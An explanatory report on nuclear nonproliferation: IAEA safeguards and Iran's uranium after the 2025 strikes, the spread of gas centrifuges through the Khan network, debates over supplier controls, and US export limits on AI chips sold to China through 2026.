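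Plutonium from ordinary power reactors is less suitable for bombs than plutonium made for weapons, but SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks nuclear arsenals, says it would work even in a first-generation weapon. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* argues that governments should forbid commercial reprocessing and enrichment unless they have highly credible assurances against diversion. The arithmetic for large reprocessing plants supports that view and helps explain why suppliers set stricter terms for reprocessing technology than for reactors.

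### Iraq's secret programme and the Additional Protocol

In the 1980s, inspectors visited Iraq's declared research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found nothing missing. Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings on the same site and at plants elsewhere. Their main method used large electromagnets to separate uranium isotopes, as the United States had done during the Second World War. Better accounting would not have revealed this work, and the inspectors had no routine right to enter the buildings where it took place.

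After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the power to go anywhere in Iraq, and they uncovered its nuclear weapons programme within months. They later learned that Iraq had also begun a crash project in 1990 to make a bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its safeguarded reactor fuel, but the war interrupted the work.

The agency could already request a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but it needed grounds for suspicion, and in Iraq it had lacked the information to establish them. Its member governments accepted some improvements under existing agreements, such as earlier notice of new plants. Other improvements needed new legal authority, so in 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol to provide it.

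A country that adopts the Additional Protocol must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research and any workshops that make centrifuge parts, even if they hold no nuclear material. It must also report its exports of specialised nuclear equipment, so that inspectors can compare what a seller says it shipped with what the buyer says it has. The protocol also lets inspectors visit many more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, though they still can't search the country at will. Adoption is voluntary, and by about 2021, 136 states had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA.

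### Iran since the June 2025 strikes

Iran applied the Additional Protocol for several years without ratifying it, then stopped in February 2021. Inspectors also lost access to its centrifuge workshops that month, so they had lost count of Iran's centrifuges long before its enrichment plants were bombed.

Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, and Iran suspended cooperation with it by law in July. Iran and the agency agreed in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

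The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report to its board in June, still had to use stockpile figures for 13 June 2025. The agency estimated that Iran then had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 percent. At 60 percent, the 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than ten significant quantities. This is consistent with a warning from the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, reported in ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), that Iran could build as many as ten bombs with it. Iran would probably enrich the uranium further before building them.

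The agency can't say how much of this uranium still exists or where it all is. Radio Farda reported in September that the agency believes more than 200 kg of the most enriched material survived, in tunnels at Isfahan and at the Natanz site. Satellite images have shown regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance, but inspectors can't check what the vehicles are doing. The agency aims to detect a diversion of this kind of material within a month, but inspectors have not verified the material for almost eighteen months.

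Inspectors know even less about Iran's fourth declared enrichment plant. Iran told the IAEA about it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. In November 2026, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

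Inspectors can still verify the fuel at the Bushehr power station, where they carried out their only inspections in Iran in the latest quarter, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Russia supplied the station and has a say in what happens there. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that inspectors first returned to Bushehr after the 2025 strikes because Russia insisted on checks during refuelling to meet the terms of its nuclear agreement with Iran. Russia's conditions as a supplier gained inspectors access to Bushehr at a time when pressure from the IAEA's board had not gained them access to any other site.

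Iran argues that its safeguards agreement makes no provision for war and that normal inspections would conflict with its security. The security concern has some merit, since telling the agency where the uranium is could help anyone planning another strike. But it doesn't explain why Iran has also kept inspectors away from ten facilities that the June 2025 strikes did not affect. The agency maintains that Iran can't suspend the agreement under any circumstances. Iran has offered to resume inspections, but only as part of a wider diplomatic settlement.

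### After a finding of non-compliance

The IAEA can do little to punish a country beyond withdrawing assistance and suspending its membership rights. If the agency's 35-nation board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it calls on the country to comply and reports it to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either. Those five are also the nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

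On 12 June 2025, the day before the first strikes, the board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate over nuclear material and activities at several undeclared sites. The board did not refer the matter to the Council until 9 September 2026, when 23 members voted in favour, China, Russia and Niger voted against, and eight abstained. In a joint statement in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, Britain and the United States said that referral was mandatory and that the board had delayed it to give Iran more time.

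Iran's foreign ministry denied any non-compliance in its reply, and said that what others called non-compliance resulted from the American and Israeli attacks, as reported in Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks may explain some of the access problems since then, but the board made its original finding before they happened.

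An earlier referral in 2006 had more effect. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council ordered Iran to halt enrichment and imposed sanctions when it refused. Iran kept enriching. The 2015 nuclear deal suspended those sanctions, but Britain, France and Germany brought them back in September 2025 through a procedure that no permanent member could veto. Russia and China reject the result and oppose new measures. The Council met in October 2026 to discuss the latest referral, which Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described as largely symbolic.

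A country can also leave the treaty on three months' notice. In 1992, inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples, and the IAEA's board reported this to the UN Security Council the next year. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, fourteen years after the inspectors' findings first gave other governments warning.

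### The proposed fissile material treaty

None of this stops the recognised weapon states from making more material for bombs. In 1993, the UN General Assembly called for a worldwide ban on such production, usually known as the fissile material cut-off treaty. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, was given the task of negotiating it. The Conference agreed on a negotiating mandate in 1995 and set up a committee in 1998, but the committee met for only a few weeks and the Conference has never produced a treaty text.

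Since 2009, Pakistan has been the main open opponent of the proposed fissile material cut-off treaty. It argues that banning only future production would preserve India's advantage in existing stocks, and that the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2008 exemption for India worsened the imbalance. Other governments disagree over whether the treaty should cover existing stocks, and some are reluctant to support it but less open about it.

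The United States, Russia, Britain and France have each announced that they no longer produce fissile material for weapons. China is thought to have stopped in the 1980s but has never formally said so, while India, Pakistan and North Korea still produce it. To verify even a ban on new production, inspectors would need regular access to enrichment and reprocessing plants in all of these countries, including some built for weapons programmes and never designed for outside accounting.

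## How the gas centrifuge spread despite supplier controls

Enriching uranium was once so difficult that only a rich industrial state could attempt it, but the gas centrifuge gradually changed that. American scientists used one to separate uranium isotopes in 1941, and within about forty years Pakistan was copying European machines to make material for a bomb. Supplier controls have since delayed several centrifuge programmes and helped expose others, but they did not stop Pakistan, Iran or North Korea from enriching uranium.

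### Smaller plants that are harder to find

The first large enrichment plants mostly used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push uranium hexafluoride through a porous barrier that lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily. Each barrier enriches the uranium only slightly, so a plant needs hundreds or thousands of large compressors to repeat the step.

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared the scale of diffusion and centrifuge plants in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), in a passage that Milan (2025) quotes in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*. The wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under a single roof, and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen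 technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

A centrifuge plant is also much harder to find than a diffusion plant. Wood and colleagues put its power use at about 160 watts per square metre, roughly that of a restaurant, against 10,000 for a diffusion plant. They concluded that infrared cameras could not distinguish it from other buildings, and that the little gas it leaks could not be detected more than a few kilometres away. They may have been slightly too pessimistic about heat, since Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, credits a heat signature with the probable discovery of a covert North Korean plant at Kangson. Even so, investigators usually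 need some other clue about where to look.

The chokepoint has weakened even though four operators still hold nearly all the world's commercial enrichment capacity, because reactor fuel takes far more enrichment work than a small arsenal does. Wood and colleagues calculated that a plant just large enough to fuel one commercial reactor could make highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year. A government that wants a few bombs can therefore manage with a plant too small to compete in the fuel market.

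### From Virginia to Khan's customers, 1941–2004

Jesse Beams and his colleagues at the University of Virginia carried out the 1941 experiment, according to Jack Boureston's history of the centrifuge in Nuclear Engineering International. Their machines were not yet reliable, and the wartime bomb project dropped them. After the war, the United States dominated enrichment with its diffusion plants, and the government decided that centrifuges were no real alternative. Five years after that decision, American spies learned that Soviet scientists had made important advances, according to Kemp's *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (2009).

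The Soviet Union had German and Austrian help in developing the centrifuge. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, led some of the experimental work until he left the country in 1956. From 1958 to 1960 he worked with Beams in Virginia, and they exchanged information with the American and West German atomic energy authorities. Knowledge of the centrifuge had reached the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany well before the first trigger list.

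European governments had a commercial reason to develop centrifuges, because they worried that America's near-monopoly on enriched uranium could leave their power stations without fuel. West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970 to develop centrifuges together, and their industrial partners founded Urenco the next year. By the mid-1970s, new sellers in the nuclear trade included China, Italy, South Africa and West Germany, according to *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019).

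Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got access to classified centrifuge designs in 1974 while working at a Dutch laboratory that did contract work for Urenco's Dutch partner. A veteran of the programme told Boureston that the Dutch partner was in a hurry to set up a German machine and let Khan see a lot of data on it. Khan left for Pakistan in 1975, three years before the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) published its first guidelines.

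Pakistan had decided on a weapons programme in about 1972 and was pursuing both plutonium and enriched uranium. Boureston suggests that Pakistan may have concentrated on enrichment after the United States pressed other countries not to help it with reprocessing. If so, successful control of the plutonium route encouraged Pakistan to enrich uranium, which was easier to hide. It bought equipment through agents in its embassies, enriched enough uranium for several weapons and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

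Khan also sold the technology. Iran obtained centrifuge blueprints through a foreign middleman in about 1987 and later acquired some 2,000 components. Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges in 1997, along with most of the parts for another 200. It then ordered 10,000 of a more advanced type, and parts for them began arriving in December 2002. North Korea received designs, a few assembled machines and a shopping list for thousands more, mostly from the late 1990s.

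By 2000, American and British intelligence agencies knew that Khan was supplying Libya. They tracked parts from the factory to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and had it stopped in 2003. Libya gave up its programme that December, and the United States had removed the equipment by March 2004. After months of denials, Pakistan confirmed at the end of 2003 that Khan had passed enrichment know-how to all three countries.

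Pakistani officials blamed the exports on Khan and his associates, but Gheorghe reports that experts doubt this because the government itself had an interest in exporting centrifuges. Pakistan was outside the NSG, and no member could veto its sales. NSG members could still restrict Khan's network because it needed European equipment and contacts. After the network came to light, Braun and Chyba called this kind of trade "second-tier proliferation" and saw it as a strong challenge to controls that work through suppliers.

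### Kemp's case against relying on technology controls

In a 2014 study, Kemp examined 21 centrifuge programmes in 20 countries to find out whether export controls could still keep a country from enriching uranium for a bomb. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he also studied what it takes to make a centrifuge and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. Once-secret American and British government studies supported his view that many countries could build a basic centrifuge.

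He found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). He thought many or most of today's developing countries could match those resources. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reports in his review of the study, *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, that 13 of the 20 countries needed no outside help.

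Kemp argues that the gas centrifuge spread because its basic design has hardly changed since the 1960s, while ordinary manufacturing has improved almost everywhere. In the 1950s, a would-be proliferator needed state-of-the-art tools that a few countries could refuse to sell. That barrier faded in the 1970s and 1980s, and Kemp believes that nearly every state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or any material that exporters could control. He concludes that supply controls can no longer prevent proliferation, and that governments should put more effort into addressing the threats and the desire for status that lead states to want nuclear weapons.

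He did not propose abolishing the controls. He thought they still made it harder to build high-performance centrifuges or to make a bomb without using centrifuges. They could also worsen a country's own weaknesses, as they did in Libya and possibly Iraq, where the government struggled to run a research programme.

This is good evidence that a moderately capable country can develop a simple centrifuge, but it is less clear that the countries suppliers worry about most could do the same. The independent developers included Italy and Sweden, which had strong industries. Pakistan, Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea all used foreign designs or parts. Carnegie (2010), introducing a discussion with two writers on nuclear trade, generalised that countries and groups seeking weapons rarely build their programmes alone. They would probably not risk smuggling if they could easily do without it.

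Countries that chose complex centrifuge designs over simpler ones may have misjudged their own abilities. Pakistan had been planning a simpler centrifuge before it switched to Khan's designs. Kemp estimates that it then took six years to complete its centrifuge, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed simple machines themselves.

### What controls did to the buyers

Montgomery, a political scientist, uses the same comparison to argue that the Khan network slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. He chose the network as a case where imported technology should have helped a great deal, and looked at what happened after the drawings and parts arrived. Khan had stolen incomplete and inaccurate plans for a design Urenco had already abandoned. The plans also lacked what Montgomery calls tacit knowledge, the skill engineers gain through practice and can't put into a manual.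 Khan's customers inherited these problems and often received used or broken parts.

Libya's centrifuge programme is the clearest failure. Libya told the IAEA that it had never produced a working centrifuge, despite help from a European expert that began in the 1980s. In January 2004, inspectors found its centrifuge components and a machine shop for making more, all still in unopened boxes. Export controls explain only part of this failure, since the equipment had arrived. Montgomery also points to poor management and a lack of purpose, because Libya may have wanted the programme partly as a bargaining chip.

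Iran did better, but slowly. It tested its first complete cascade, of 164 machines, in April 2006, about nineteen years after buying the blueprints. It had suspended enrichment for part of that time under diplomatic pressure, so the technical delay was somewhat shorter. Iran knew the original centrifuge was poor, but could not test a new design until 2009.

Buying abroad also made customers easier to detect. They all used much the same parts, so an intelligence agency that recognised an order from one country knew what to look for from another. When investigators broke up the network, they learned about its customers' plans as well. Montgomery adds that knowledge of the machines helped foreign agencies sabotage Iran's plant, including with the Stuxnet computer worm. Wood and colleagues report that fear of detection had already lost Khan one sale, when Iraq turned down his offer because it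 suspected a sting.

Lisa Langdon Koch called such results the "secondary effects" of supply-side controls in the subtitle of *Frustration and Delay* (2019). Bunn, Malin and colleagues found in *Preventing Black-Market Trade in Nuclear Technology* (2018) that blocking purchases had sometimes slowed nuclear weapons programmes and raised their costs, giving diplomacy more chance to work.

Foreign help clearly sped up Iraq's centrifuge programme, which complicates Montgomery's argument. The programme began in the summer of 1987 and floundered at first. Several disaffected German engineers then helped Iraq build a modified version of an old Urenco machine, which it tested just before the Gulf War began in January 1991. Some of the help came from experts at a German company that had worked with Urenco. The Dutch had tightened security after Khan's theft, but Boureston found that others had not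 applied the lesson more widely. The war ended the programme five years before Iraq expected to run a cascade of 500 machines.

Montgomery is too generous in calling the overall effect of the centrifuge's spread a nonproliferation success. Pakistan got its bomb. North Korea chose the better of the Pakistani designs and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. Centrifuges have helped it build a larger arsenal, although its first test, in 2006, used plutonium. Despite its difficulties, Iran had built up its stockpile of highly enriched uranium by June 2025.

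Kemp and Montgomery disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kemp denies that controls can stop a determined state from building centrifuges, and the cases of Pakistan and North Korea support him. He mostly accepts the more modest claim that controls delay a program, which the evidence from Libya and Iran supports. But much of that delay came from the buyers' decision to import a difficult design. A government that started with a simple machine of its own could avoid some of the delay, and it would place fewer foreign orders that could be noticed.

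Other governments also have to use the time, as Britain and the United States did in Libya, where they negotiated the end of the programme before it had enriched any useful amount of uranium. They did less well with North Korea, whose order for aluminium tubes of a telltale size was a useful warning. Montgomery thinks a better response could have constrained the programme.

### Gheorghe's case for the suppliers' cartel

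Gheorghe argues that controls have done more than delay proliferation. When many suppliers compete, a buyer can use that competition to get better technology and looser conditions. The great powers can prevent this by forming a cartel, in which suppliers agree on what to sell and on what terms. She expects cartels to work best when one great power dominates or when rivalry between great powers is mild.

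To test this, she compiled a record of nuclear trade from 1939 to 2014, using sources in eight languages, documents from twenty archives and dozens of interviews. She identified the providers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. She then compared changes in this trade with the number of states that had the bomb or were trying to get it. Of the ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, seven did so by 1974, before the NSG existed. Two more did so between 1975 and 1990, and only North Korea has since. South Africa gave up its weapons around 1990.

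South Korea is her best example of a cartel at work. In 1969 the Nixon administration began to reduce America's military presence abroad, and President Park Chung-hee decided South Korea needed at least the ability to make a bomb quickly. His government asked Canada for reactors and France for a reprocessing plant. The United States persuaded France to withdraw its offer in return for compensation, and threatened to cut off funding for reactors South Korea had already bought from American companies. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. South Korea began to back down in January 1976. American analysts had thought it could have a bomb within ten years, but by 1981 a new president, Chun Doo-hwan, had ended the effort.

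In *Article Review 136*, Early (2020) doubts that the cartel deserves so much of the credit, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), nuclear-weapon-free zones and other agreements were also growing stronger over these years. Suppliers may also have learned from India's 1974 test which technologies were too dangerous to sell. Gheorghe's broad trends fit all these explanations. The South Korean case is more persuasive because the documents show American officials blocking particular sales, but those officials were also threatening an ally that depended on the United States.

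Gheorghe's data are also less informative about centrifuges, because she counts sales of whole plants between governments and leaves out the trade in components, which was most of Khan's business. South Korea wanted a reprocessing plant, which would have been much harder to assemble from smuggled parts than a centrifuge plant. Gheorghe treats Iran and North Korea as exceptions that had to find a supplier outside the cartel. That is reasonable for nuclear trade as a whole, but they were two of Khan's three known customers.

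She also predicts that suppliers will compete more freely as several rival great powers emerge. In her data, Saudi Arabia was the only state in 2014 still working towards the ability to make a bomb at short notice. The United States has since agreed to study enrichment there, partly because it feared losing business to Russia and China. This fits her prediction, though Early suggests waiting ten or twenty years to see whether sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants increase.

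### Why so few states have the bomb

According to the publisher's description of Gheorghe's later book, *Market of Doom*, more than thirty states have sought nuclear weapons and only ten have acquired them. If Kemp is right about the centrifuge, a lack of technology can't fully explain why the others haven't.

Monteiro and Debs argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* that a state needs both the willingness and the opportunity to build a bomb. In their account, it is willing only if it faces a grave threat and has no ally that can reliably protect it. Most states are not in that position. Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany all explored nuclear weapons but, in Montgomery's reading, had no strong motive to continue. Argentina and Brazil went somewhat further before they also lost interest.

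The NPT probably strengthens this restraint, because a state is safer without nuclear weapons if its neighbours don't have them either. In 2014 Jenkins counted only nine states that were known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear work after joining the treaty. Kemp thinks many governments are content to be able to make a bomb in case they ever need one. They could lose their economic and security ties with the United States if they built one, and few would risk that unless they faced a serious threat.

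American alliances have prevented some of the proliferation that people may think export controls prevented. Bell and colleagues (2023) argue that these alliances reduce allies' need for nuclear weapons, and that American nonproliferation policies taken together have helped keep proliferation slow. They also see a tension in these policies, because civilian nuclear cooperation gives Washington leverage over a partner's programme but also spreads knowledge that the partner could use for weapons.

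Supply controls and a government's desire for a bomb also affect each other. South Korea wanted a bomb because it doubted American protection, and it gave up partly because the United States could cut off its suppliers. A control that delays a programme by ten years may stop a government that is unsure it wants a bomb, since its leaders or the threats it faces may change in that time. It is less likely to stop a country like Pakistan, which had fought India repeatedly and had no ally willing to protect it with nuclear weapons.

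Volpe (2015) found in *Proliferation Persuasion* that only a handful of countries have acquired the technology to make fissile material, and that most of them have delayed or forgone building weapons. Germany and the Netherlands have Urenco plants on their territory, and Japan can both enrich uranium and separate plutonium. All three rely on American protection. If they came to doubt it, export controls on centrifuge parts would do little to restrain them.

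## US limits on AI chips for China, from thresholds to licensed sales

The entry for a simple centrifuge can stay unchanged on a control list for decades, but AI chips become several times faster every few years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls these chips mainly by speed, and since October 2022 it has repeatedly had to decide how fast the chips sold to China can be. At first it tried to keep the best chips out of China entirely. By 2026 it was licensing sales of Nvidia's H200, on which the US government collects a 25 percent tariff, and the Chinese government was holding up most of the deliveries.

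### The limits of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) issued its first limits on 7 October, and those on chips took effect two weeks later. A chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both a threshold for processing speed and one for how fast it could exchange data with other chips, not counting memory. A client note from the law firm Covington (2022) puts the second threshold at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s). Officials would presume denial for nearly all applications, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

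BIS now calls its speed measure total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Each step counts as two operations, which explains the 2. Chipmakers already count this way in their published specifications, so anyone can work out a chip's TPP by multiplying the published number of operations by their bit length. Nvidia's H100, its best chip in 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

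989 × 16 = 15,824

The H100 can also perform about twice as many 8-bit operations, which gives almost the same result. Both results were more than three times the limit of 4,800.

The 2022 rule used the same product of speed and bit length without yet naming it. Its limits were very close to the specifications of the A100, Nvidia's previous flagship, which performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and exchanges data at exactly 600 GB/s.

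The link speed mattered because developers train a large AI model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results. If the links are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia could slow the link and leave the processor unchanged. It made the A800 from the A100 and the H800 from the H100, each with a link of 400 GB/s, and sold both lawfully in China.

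The H800's slower link was a modest handicap. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek used the chip for its language model. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work so that the chips could calculate while exchanging data.

In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped using interconnect speed as a test for controlling chips. Any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needed a licence, and the H800 scored 15,824. BIS explained that chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as quoted by Export Compliance Daily.

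The revision also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. Without it, a seller could have avoided the 4,800 threshold by splitting a powerful processor into several smaller ones. A chip with a density of 5.92 or more needed a licence if its TPP was at least 1,600. Chips below these limits fell into a lower band if they had a TPP of at least 2,400, or of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Sellers could ship these to China if they notified BIS first and it raised no objection.

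Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, avoided even the lower band. It is a cut-down H100 that performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368, which is 32 below the 2,400 threshold. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, giving it a density of 2.9. Nvidia announced it in November 2023, along with two smaller chips, the L20 and L2.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
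| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | No licence needed until the October 2023 rule |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 | No licence needed until the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No licence needed until April 2025; approved for sale in August 2025 |
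| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |

TPP leaves out memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. Faster memory helps more with inference, which means running a finished model, than with training. To produce each word of an answer, the chip has to read much of the model from memory, and it often spends longer reading than calculating. The H20's TPP was less than a sixth of the H100's, but the H20 performed as well or better on some inference work.

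### A 15 percent share of revenue

In April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for inventory and supply orders it could no longer use. It also started planning another chip for China, the B30, which would use a slower kind of memory that the rules did not restrict.

Four months later, BIS approved sales of the H20 and of AMD's MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's main American rival. In return, the US government was to receive 15 percent of the proceeds.

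The Congressional Research Service identified two possible legal obstacles to this payment. The Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS from charging fees for licences. The constitutional ban does not cover user fees, but in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than the services the exporter used. A 15 percent share of revenue also depends on the value of the goods sold. Even if a court accepted the payment as a user fee, it would still have to reconcile it with the Act's ban on licence fees.

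Perhaps the best defence of the payments is that Nvidia and AMD agreed to make them. The two companies were also the best placed to sue, but they wanted the licences.

China's government then discouraged the purchases. It raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In September, China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had broken the conditions of a 2020 antitrust review. Those conditions require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors, so complying with American export controls can force Nvidia to break them.

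China seems to have wanted to limit its dependence on Nvidia. Three months after the antitrust announcement, the United States offered a far better chip, and Beijing restricted that one too. The Congressional Research Service suggested that China might be using its security complaints to get access to better chips, and that may also have been part of its motive.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

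President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the US government. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 6.7 times the H20's.

BIS put the decision into a rule in January. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The memory limit closes the gap that Nvidia had used with the H20. As in 2022, BIS seems to have based the limits on particular products. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names alongside the H200, has a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so it stays under the presumption of denial.

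The chip must also have been on commercial sale in the United States when the rule was published. Nvidia therefore can't use this route for a new chip designed to fall just under the limits, as the A800, H800 and H20 were. Applicants must explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch, and the American laboratory that tests the shipment checks that the chips match the application.

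Several of the Bureau of Industry and Security's other conditions protect American customers more than they restrict China's army. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. Making chips for China must not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. A separate condition requires the seller to certify that the sale is not for a prohibited or military user.

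The Chinese buyer must also screen the people who rent time on the chips and keep unauthorised users out. The application must list any expected remote users that are based, or have a parent company based, in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, doubt that American officials can check much of this. Once the chips are in China, a buyer can move them or hide the real user behind a shell company, and civilian firms there often work with the military.

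The January arrangement also changed how the government gets paid. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but Nvidia must bring the chips to the United States before shipping them to China, because BIS still presumes denial for exports from outside the United States (Covington, 2026). Once the chips arrive, the laboratory tests them and the government collects a 25 percent import tariff. The tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the export rule (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

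This is legally safer than a share of export revenue, because the Constitution bans taxes on exports but not on imports. The objection still has some force, since a tax on a chip imported only to be re-exported to China is, in substance, a tax on exports.

### What Washington approved and Beijing let in

By May 2026, the United States had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company was understood to be allowed up to 100,000 chips. That would be up to one million chips in total. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that Washington had licensed more buyers by July.

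On 14 July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He included Hong Kong, which American export rules treat the same way as the mainland. In August, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s.

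Beijing was by then rationing the chips itself. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a July report in the technology publication The Information that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited numbers to train models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000, and Beijing wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. By early November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland.

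Later that month, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter ending 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she also said shipments had stopped, without explaining why or for how long.

The revenue is hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile of 600,000 chips. Even at $20,000 a chip, which would be cheap for an H200, $2.4 billion pays for only 120,000. The other 480,000 are very unlikely to have arrived much earlier, given what Kessler told Congress in July. Nvidia may not yet have counted them as sold, or the stockpile estimate may be too high. The revenue figure is more reliable because it comes from the company's accounts.

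Chinese companies wanted more than their government allowed. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful chip that meets the export rules, for a combined list price of over $35 billion. The H200 licences therefore cover only part of the trade, and customers may buy weaker chips in very large numbers when better ones are scarce.

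### Rare earths and the trade truce

American officials have usually said that export controls protect national security and are not negotiable. That position became hard to maintain in 2025, when China used its own chokepoint, rare earths. These are 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

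In April 2025, during a tariff war with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including the dysprosium and terbium used in those magnets. The resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*).

Washington responded with restrictions, including a licence requirement on chip-design software that it dropped in July in exchange for magnets. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that month that allowing H20 chip sales to China again was also part of the magnet deal. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS reportedly held back other actions against China during the tariff talks. Some former officials objected that the United States had previously refused to negotiate over such controls.

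In October 2025, China added five more rare earths to its list and claimed control over some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, an approach similar to the US foreign direct product rule. Weeks later, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea and agreed on a truce. The United States lowered some tariffs, China paused the October controls for a year, and both governments suspended some other export restrictions. Trump's decision on the H200 followed in December.

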